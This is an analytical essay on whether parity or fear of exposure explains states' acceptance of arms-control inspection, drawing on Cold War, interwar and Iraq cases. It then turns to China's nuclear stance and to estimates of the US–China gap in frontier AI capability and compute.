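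At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and much about its forces was already public. Soviet leaders, whose secrecy was hiding weakness, rejected the idea as a licence to spy. For several years afterwards, American politicians worried about a nonexistent Soviet lead in bombers, and then in missiles, until satellite photographs disproved it in 1961. A weaker state may therefore have more reason to keep inspectors out, since an accurate count would show a stronger rival how little it had to fear.

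Yet the Soviet Union did accept inspection while it was behind, in a place where it had nothing to protect. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military activity on the continent and let the parties inspect one another's stations there, but it did not allow inspectors onto Soviet territory. Coe and Vaynman see this as evidence that neither ideology nor unfamiliarity with inspection caused the Soviet refusals elsewhere.

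In the test-ban talks that ended in 1963, both sides accepted the principle of inspection but could not agree on the details. The United States and Britain wanted visits because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven, a small gap, but Soviet officials had long regarded compulsory visits as a cover for espionage. According to a top-secret 1963 paper for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the main Soviet worry was that inspectors travelling around the country might find targets for an American strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Soviet leaders also objected, according to the paper, to having any authority on their soil that they did not control.

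In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so information about targets was more useful to Washington than to Moscow. This imbalance made inspection more dangerous for the Soviet Union, though neither government demanded equal forces as a condition for a ban.

A year later, Washington proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspection to check the freeze. Moscow refused the inspectors, and also opposed the freeze because it would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. American officials also feared that checks on re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would reveal American warhead designs, and they decided that visits to certain weapons factories would not be in the national interest. At one stage in the talks, the Soviet side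 itself proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

An offer of inspection in these years is poor evidence that the government making it was willing to be inspected. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and give the United States the moral high ground.

### Unequal ceilings and the Jackson amendment

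By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. The SALT I interim agreement of May 1972 froze missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 1,618 launchers for intercontinental missiles and 950 on submarines, against 1,054 and 710 for the United States. President Nixon could accept the lower figures because the agreement left out bombers and did not limit warheads per missile, and the United States was ahead in both.

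SALT I involved no on-site inspections. Satellites could count silos and submarines, so the negotiators limited those instead of the missiles themselves. The agreement shows that two governments can sign unequal limits on their central weapons when each has strengths elsewhere. Because it did not require inspectors, it is not evidence of whether unequal powers would accept them.

Many senators disliked the higher Soviet figures. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, added an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. Congress passed it in September 1972, asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. After that, American negotiators needed equal numbers to have much hope of ratification. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev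 agreed on a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal totals.

This episode may partly explain why people attach importance to parity. Senators had accepted an unequal agreement and then found it embarrassing, so after that a treaty had to be equal to pass the Senate. That is a good reason to expect any American president to insist on equal terms, but it does not mean inspection between unequal powers would fail for strategic reasons.

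SALT II is also the best evidence that parity was not enough to secure on-site inspection. In 1979 the two countries had comparable forces and the treaty set equal limits, yet neither gained the right to enter the other's missile bases. The Senate never voted on the treaty, and much of the dispute over it was about whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating.

### The acceptance of inspectors in 1986 and 1987

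The first compulsory military inspections the Soviet Union accepted on its own territory covered conventional forces in Europe, where the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more troops and tanks than NATO. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members outvoted him and sent him to negotiate. A month later, the countries of the two alliances and Europe's neutral states signed an agreement in Stockholm that let them inspect one another's military activities in Europe.

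INF followed the same pattern, since the Soviet Union accepted inspectors as well as the larger cuts. In the last year of the talks, it asked for more access than the United States would give. The Americans had proposed stationing inspectors at the gates of missile factories, and Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, said they should be allowed inside. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were bluffs, though papers from one of Gorbachev's advisers suggest Soviet officials were seriously considering them.

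The Americans, meanwhile, were retreating from their own demand for inspection "anytime, anywhere". Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast-cereal factory. More seriously, it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspection altogether. The demand had carried little risk while the Soviets were certain to refuse, but officials examined it much more closely once Moscow might accept.

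START fits the parity account well. In 1991 the two nuclear forces were similar in size, and the treaty set equal limits and required more elaborate inspections than before. But its negotiators could borrow procedures from INF, and the Soviet leadership had already accepted the principle of inspection, so we cannot tell from START how much parity contributed. START inspections began after the Soviet Union had broken up, when Russia's economy was a fraction of America's, so if parity mattered, it was parity in nuclear forces and not in national strength.

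### A model without a parity condition

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain the record by what inspectors would learn. They argue that arms control requires monitoring that reveals enough to show compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. They model this as a game between a state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it.

In each round, the monitoring state either takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers a way to divide what the two states are disputing. The arming state decides whether to let monitors in and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. An attempt is costly and has a limited chance of success. Everyone finds out at once if it succeeds, but the monitoring state may not detect a failed attempt.

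Without an agreement, the arming state keeps its doors closed and arms, and the other state puts up with this or responds at a cost. Both could gain by avoiding the expense. The saving gives the monitoring state something to offer in return for restraint, and it can withdraw the reward if it catches the other side cheating. A deal that relies only on satellites and spies is possible when

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

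Here *τ* is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round. *S* is the total saving from the deal, *W* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. *δ*, which is below 1, discounts later rounds. The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the largest reward the arming state could lose. The right side is the expected gain from an attempt, less its cost.

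If *δ* is 0.9, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 0.05, *S* is 1, *W* is 8 and *V* is 2.5, the condition holds when *τ* is at least about 0.44. Satellites are therefore good enough if they catch half of all attempts, but not if they catch only a quarter. More valuable weapons require closer monitoring. If the new weapons were worth 9 instead of 8, the threshold would rise to about 0.55.

When satellites fall short, inspectors can raise *τ*. But they may also learn where to strike, which weapons work badly or how far a rival's research has gone. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the agreement. The arming state can see this coming and refuses to open up that far. Inspection is therefore possible only if

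*τ*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *τ*<sub>max</sub>,

where *τ*<sub>min</sub> is the least monitoring that deters cheating and *τ*<sub>max</sub> is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If the first exceeds the second, no inspection scheme will satisfy both governments, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

If inspectors could learn nothing of military use, the upper limit would disappear. A deal would then always exist in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, even if the arming state could quickly gain a decisive new capability and its rival could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, the monitoring state would see any breakout as it began and would be in no worse a position than without an agreement. Both sides would save the cost of the race in the meantime.

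This contradicts Daley's argument that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would refuse monitoring less than it appears to. In Daley's argument, the leading state refuses because early warning would help its rival respond, and the model includes such warning among the dangers of openness.

How severe the problem is depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Checks must be more intrusive for small items that a state can make quickly, at many sites, or in factories that look civilian. They are riskier if the same sites hold other secrets or the government is secretive in general. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring many military bases. Turning that material into bombs is a smaller job that a state could hide at any of those bases, so a ban on it would be much harder to check.

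Parity is not one of the conditions, though the balance of power can affect the numbers in them. An already weak state may lose more from the same disclosure because its rival is better able to act on it. Parity might therefore make inspection easier by making disclosure less dangerous, and safer inspection methods could provide some of the same benefit.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that a belief in superiority should not prevent a deal, because even a government that wants superiority would prefer to spend less to get it. That is true only if the rival will concede superiority in exchange for something, which Moscow would not do in 1964.

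### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

The paper applies its model to the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It calculates that the arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors had to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime,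 and almost all the obstructed visits involved sites tied to the regime's security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This is good evidence that a government may refuse inspection even when it is complying. It is weaker evidence against the view that inspection depends on parity. Iraq could do little to stop the United States from exploiting what inspectors learned, and a country able to retaliate might have been less afraid of inspectors. Someone who thinks inspection needs mutual vulnerability could reasonably cite Iraq as support.

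The interwar record is harder to reconcile with the parity view. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten that Britain and the United States each kept. The treaty had no inspectors because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The British Admiralty wrote that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts in such matters".

Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly, and factories that built civil aircraft could switch to building bombers. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had used it in Germany after the First World War, and France wanted it in any new agreement. Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French saw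 how little Britain had, they might stop believing its promise to defend them. The Americans feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Britain therefore feared inspection by a friendly country that it had promised to protect. This fear is easier to explain by what the inspectors would have found than by unequal forces. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether negotiators had tried to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. They found little support for this in the documents, partly because each government described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

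The argument that satellites made SALT I possible by removing the need for inspectors is based on a comparison with the 1964 freeze, a similar proposal that failed. However, the Soviet Union also caught up in missiles between 1964 and 1972. Either change could have produced the agreement, so the comparison does not show which one did.

The two rounds of INF talks are a better test because the strategic balance was roughly equal throughout. The talks of 1980 to 1983 failed and those of 1985 to 1987 succeeded, so something other than parity must have changed, possibly the inspection method. Late in 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates, and the laboratory later built a full-scale demonstration site. The resulting X-ray scanner could check a missile's second stage through its canister and tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25, while revealing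 little else about the SS-25. Soviet officials took the limits on imaging seriously enough to complain later that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

### Politics and the search for advantage

Technology explains only part of the change between the two rounds, because Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had mostly been an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Gorbachev was willing to let inspectors embarrass the army, and he may have welcomed a closer look at his own military industry.

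Coe and Vaynman describe this as a reassessment of the risk, and it was. But if leaders can change their minds about the risk when the facts about their weapons have not changed, politics must be part of the explanation. It would also be circular to infer that the risk was mild from the fact that leaders accepted inspection. The INF case avoids this problem because documents record officials discussing the risk before they agreed. The evidence for the Soviet side in earlier decades is thinner, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that records of Moscow's internal discussions are hard to obtain.

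Gallagher argues that people decide how much verification they need according to what they already believe about the adversary and the use of nuclear weapons. Technical objections to a treaty can conceal opposition to any treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspection had no drawbacks, supporters of a treaty could give the sceptics all the inspection they asked for. That would expose insincere objections, but it would not win the votes of people who oppose the treaty for other reasons.

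Gallagher describes a proposal from the early 1950s that has elements of both accounts. A State Department advisory panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended limiting nuclear forces so that neither side feared a "sudden knock-out blow". Monitoring would detect major violations without requiring more openness than Moscow could tolerate. The United States was still far ahead, and the panel wanted Washington to explain to Americans why superiority could not protect them for long.

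A government can also accept equal treaty terms while seeking an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer distinguishes three aims that governments have pursued through negotiation: disarmament, stability (forces that give neither side a reason to strike first), and advantage over an opponent they consider dangerous. The same treaty can serve all three. In a memorandum of May 1969, Henry Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

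The ABM Treaty is Maurer's main example. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird wanted 12 American missile-defence sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first of them, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and his deputy then began to favour an equal, low limit for both countries, because it would hold the Soviet Union to about the level that Congress would fund. Equal numbers also suited them because they expected American technology to improve faster, and the treaty allowed both research and withdrawal. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001.

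Governments can also trade one advantage for another. In 1922 Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States, which in return agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. This left Japan stronger close to home. Equal terms in a treaty may therefore be the result of bargaining, and they do not prove that equality between the parties made the treaty possible.

### Was parity necessary?

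In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) reject the idea that states need rough parity in a capability before they will limit it. They point out that arms control can preserve an advantage, and that the weaker party may accept this if the alternative is worse. The Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany alone. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for sanctions relief.

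Both examples show that inspection can happen without parity, but in each case only one side was inspected. Germany had lost a war and Iran was under heavy economic pressure, and neither could ask to inspect the other side's weapons. These examples provide little evidence about whether a powerful state would let a weaker rival inspect it, or whether a weaker state that nobody could coerce would agree to be inspected.

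The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closer. It gives its members the same rights whatever their size, and both China and the United States belong to it. Inspectors can visit on suspicion alone, but the host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. American agencies had fought over inspectors' access in 1984, when the Pentagon favoured unimpeded access to government facilities and the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies opposed it. However, the inspectors work for an international organisation, and the members had already decided they could do without these weapons.

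Sorting the main cases by the balance of forces and by what inspectors would have learned gives the following picture.

| Balance at the time | Inspectors would have learned much of military value | Inspectors would have learned little |
|---|---|---|
| One side clearly ahead | Open Skies (1955), underground test ban (1963), freeze (1964): no inspection | Antarctic Treaty (1959): inspection |
| Rough parity | First INF talks (1980–83): no inspection | INF (1987), START (1991): inspection |

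The results follow the columns, not the rows, which favours Coe and Vaynman. The upper right of the table is the weakest part because Antarctica had no weapons to inspect, so it cannot show that a state would open its most important military sites to a stronger rival. The table also relies on judgements about how much inspectors would have learned, which people disagreed about at the time.

Parity may have been necessary but slow to take effect. On this account, Soviet leaders no longer feared for their deterrent by the 1980s, so Gorbachev could let inspectors in when he wanted to reduce tension and spending. This is plausible and fits the delay between parity and INF. But such confidence comes from having forces that would survive an attack, which a country can have with a smaller arsenal than its rival's.

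### China's refusal of nuclear talks

China offers a present-day test because it has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long refused to negotiate limits. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. They put Russia's usable stockpile at around 4,400. The American stockpile has hardly changed from SIPRI's earlier estimates of 3,708, so the United States has about six warheads for every Chinese one.

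The warhead gap is likely to narrow without closing. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites a projection of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, and Breaking Defense (2025) gives a projected maximum of 1,500 by 2035. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although it keeps most of its warheads in storage.

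Beijing usually explains its refusal to join three-way arms talks by the difference in numbers. China has rejected such talks on the grounds that its arsenal is nowhere near the size of the American and Russian ones, which should be reduced first (van der Horst and Niu, *Navigating Multipolarity*). On 16 October 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the American demand that China join disarmament talks unrealistic (Lenta.ru, *МИД Китая сделал заявление о требовании США к КНР*, 2026).

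China has also given political reasons. A day earlier, its embassy in Washington had said that arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, in particular by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). The two governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, when the balance of warheads had changed little since the meeting.

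The refusal has since softened. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. But the joint statement contained no steps towards limits. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外長：核軍控對話近期不會重啓* (2026).

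On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that China was offering to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. That would leave about 1,700 in the American stockpile, still more than twice China's total. If Trump described the offer correctly, China is asking for a smaller gap, not parity. He may have been paraphrasing loosely, and no Chinese official has confirmed the figure.

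Fear of exposure would produce the same refusal as inequality. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi report in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (2020) that Beijing believes the United States wants to undermine its nuclear deterrent. The fewer warheads a country has, the more it depends on an enemy being unable to find them. Detailed declarations and visits could help the United States plan a disarming strike, much as Soviet leaders feared in 1963. Openness would become safer for China as its force grew, even if that force never matched the American one.

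China may also be refusing because it expects to be in a stronger position later. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert quoted by Semafor, thinks the build-up came mainly from a belief that China's apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. A limit agreed now would preserve that weakness, as the 1964 freeze would have preserved the Soviet Union's. China is also reluctant to limit weapons in which it is ahead. Van der Horst and Niu expect it to reject a three-way version of INF unless the United States makes major concessions, because intermediate-range missiles are China's greatest advantage over the United States in a conflict over Taiwan.

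One small comparison suggests that warhead numbers are not the whole explanation. When Acton and colleagues wrote in 2020, China had an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches but none with the United States. Russia and the United States each had several times as many warheads as China. China's better relations with Russia explain the difference more easily than parity does, although launch notices reveal much less than an inspection would.

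### Evidence that would separate the explanations

China's response to measures that reveal little would help show whether its main objection is to exposure or to unequal arsenals. Acton and colleagues propose that China and the United States stop producing material for nuclear weapons and exchange confidential declarations of their stocks. The declarations would not reveal where any missile is, although checking the halt might require visits to enrichment plants. If exposure is the main obstacle, China should be more willing to accept the declarations than visits to its missile forces. If it refuses both until the arsenals are closer in size, the parity explanation is stronger. Refusal would not be conclusive, because China might refuse simply to keep the option of making more material.

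Comparing China's response to inspection of different weapons could also help show whether it objects to exposure or to unequal totals. American satellites have already found the new missile silos, so a visit there would reveal little about their location, whereas mobile launchers rely on concealment to survive. A government worried about exposure should therefore resist inspection of the mobile launchers more strongly, while one that objects to unequal totals has no reason to treat the two differently.

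The timing of any change in China's position would also help distinguish between the explanations. China might become more willing as its warhead numbers rise, but a larger force is also harder to destroy, so growth alone could support either explanation. It would be more revealing if China opened up after making its existing warheads safer from attack, or stayed closed after deep American cuts. If its willingness instead rose and fell with American arms sales to Taiwan, politics would be the better explanation.

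The most useful Cold War evidence would be Soviet records from 1963 and from the SALT II talks. They might show whether officials who opposed inspection were arguing about the size of the American lead, targets and secrets, or control at home. Historians have good records of this kind for the decisions of 1986. The history includes no case in which two unequal rivals, neither able to coerce the other, considered opening their most valued weapons to inspection and had a way to do it that revealed little else.

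## How far apart the United States and China are in frontier AI

Whether the United States and China are unequal rivals of this kind depends on the measure. In late 2026, the best Chinese models open to outside testing trail the best American ones by two to eight months, depending on the test. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and Nvidia is adding compute to the world's supply about 25 times as fast as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. For years, the gap between the models has remained a matter of months despite that difference in hardware.

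### Votes and percentages

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It relied on Arena, a website where people type a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Arena calculates ratings from the votes, much as chess federations calculate them from game results. In March 2026 the top American model, from Anthropic, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464.

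If two models' ratings differ by *d* points, the higher-rated one should win a share of votes equal to

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

For a difference of 39 points, *P* is about 0.56, so voters would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of pairings. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. With a gap that large, voters would prefer the American model at least 85 per cent of the time.

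News reports often put the 2026 gap at 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage has no real meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent even though no votes had changed.

Arena voters find the two countries' models about equally good for everyday requests. Their votes are weaker evidence about the abilities that worry governments, because few voters can check a long proof and none observe a model working for a day to break into a network.

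A more recent percentage has the same problem. In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at around 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the figure without explaining what it is a percentage of. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored a version of V4.1 Flash at 32 points on its new index and the leading American model at 58.

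### CAISI's eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, measures the gap in months. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

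*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

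DeepSeek's own results put the lag at about two months. The two estimates differ mainly because they come from different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so those tests are too easy to separate them. DeepSeek scored 32 per cent on CAISI's set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 for GPT-5.5, and 44 per cent on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, compared with 78.

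PortBench is also where CAISI's result is most open to objection. CAISI built the test and keeps it private, so outsiders cannot rerun it. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers controls on chip exports to China. In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Keeping a test private also prevents developers from training their models on its questions.

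These scores do not show that DeepSeek trained its model to pass public tests. The model scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, only seven points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, performed almost the same as DeepSeek's model on both tests, scoring 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 per cent on PortBench. PortBench may be hard enough to separate models that the older public test no longer can.

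### Epoch AI's longer record

The research group Epoch AI covers a longer period with a similar method, which combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time was American. But Stanford's researchers wrote that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Both findings can be right, because voters may prefer the answers of a model that solves fewer hard problems.

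The newest models in Epoch AI's comparison date from December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this lag is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries. It could overstate the gap if a Chinese company had a closed model better than the best open-weight ones.

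### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model could bring China to within weeks of the United States. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

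In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) noted that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber, biological or chemical skills. The analyst found that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the version of Artificial Analysis's index then in use, which gave more than half its weight to agent and coding tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines fitted to the Artificial Analysis index showed China overtaking the United States in late 2027, while those fitted to Epoch AI's index never crossed.

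Even estimates from a single index are uncertain. scaling01 gives Kimi K3 an Epoch score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. At that rate, the interval's width of 4.3 points equals nearly four months of progress.

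Cyber tests showed a clearer gap. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. CAISI and UK AISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on the browser test alone, so it has a wide margin of error.

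That same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated a lag of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short cyber tasks, one of the two, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched an American model released five months earlier, but on the simulated network it fell short of one released seven months earlier. The gap between the countries seems larger on long tasks than on short ones, although UK AISI has fewer long tasks and treats that evidence as weaker.

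Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with American models on an Artificial Analysis index made for comparisons over time. An American model had first reached its score on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing newer. Artificial Analysis had already tested the model by 27 October, and counting from that date would shorten the 64-day lag to 56 days. A lag in months can therefore change by half just because of when models happen to be released.

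Kimi K3.1 Pro looks further behind on a harder set of tests. In late October Artificial Analysis revised its main index so that 60 per cent of it uses private questions or withheld answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best American model by 12 points on the new version, while the best open-weight model had trailed by three on the old one. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and the leading model scored 63. Leaked questions may explain some of the change, but nobody can tell how much because the company also replaced several tests with harder ones on different subjects. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored highest of all models on one test of command-line work.

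In December, British testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. UK AISI judges in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the cyber gap has "broadly held" since July.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Period | Chinese lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, from Arena votes | March 2026 | 39 points, or 44% of votes | Measures preference on everyday requests |
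| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | Outsiders cannot rerun some of the tests |
| Epoch AI, all Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Stops before the 2026 models |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Compares open with closed, not countries |
| UK AISI, two models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber skills only |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.5 or about 5 months | Result depends on the index |
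| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64 days at release, then 93 | Moves with release dates |

The shorter estimates mostly come from votes and from indexes of everyday coding and office work. Estimates of four months or more come from harder tests, longer tasks and questions that developers have not seen. One would expect roughly this pattern if Chinese companies had concentrated on what customers use. Some Chinese experts give a similar account. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months and thinks that before DeepSeek's breakthrough it was two to three years. The longest lag Epoch AI has recorded is 14 months.

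Most of the evidence from the second half of 2026 fits a Chinese lag of three to six months on difficult work. CAISI's estimate of eight months was reasonable for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Moonshot's two later models seem to have done better. The lag may grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

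### Compute

The difference in compute is much larger. In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips China makes itself.

Customs records show where chips are but not who uses them. A Chinese company may rent a data centre in another country, and smuggled chips do not appear under their true destination. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because information is so scarce. These gaps mostly make China look weaker than it is. Even if China's true share were twice as large as estimated, the United States' share would still be more than three times China's.

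National totals also include a great deal of compute that isn't used for frontier models, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably most AI compute. It estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. All of China had roughly two million at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled units made up about a third of China's total. China could therefore come close to matching one leading American company if it gave most of its chips to a single project, but so far it has spread them out. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong companies in China.

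China is further behind the United States in its supply of new chips than in its existing stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on paper, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of the estimate most favourable to Huawei.

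Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. The company has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and Chinese factories are only beginning to produce their own. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Adding smuggled memory equal to ten times China's domestic supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent.

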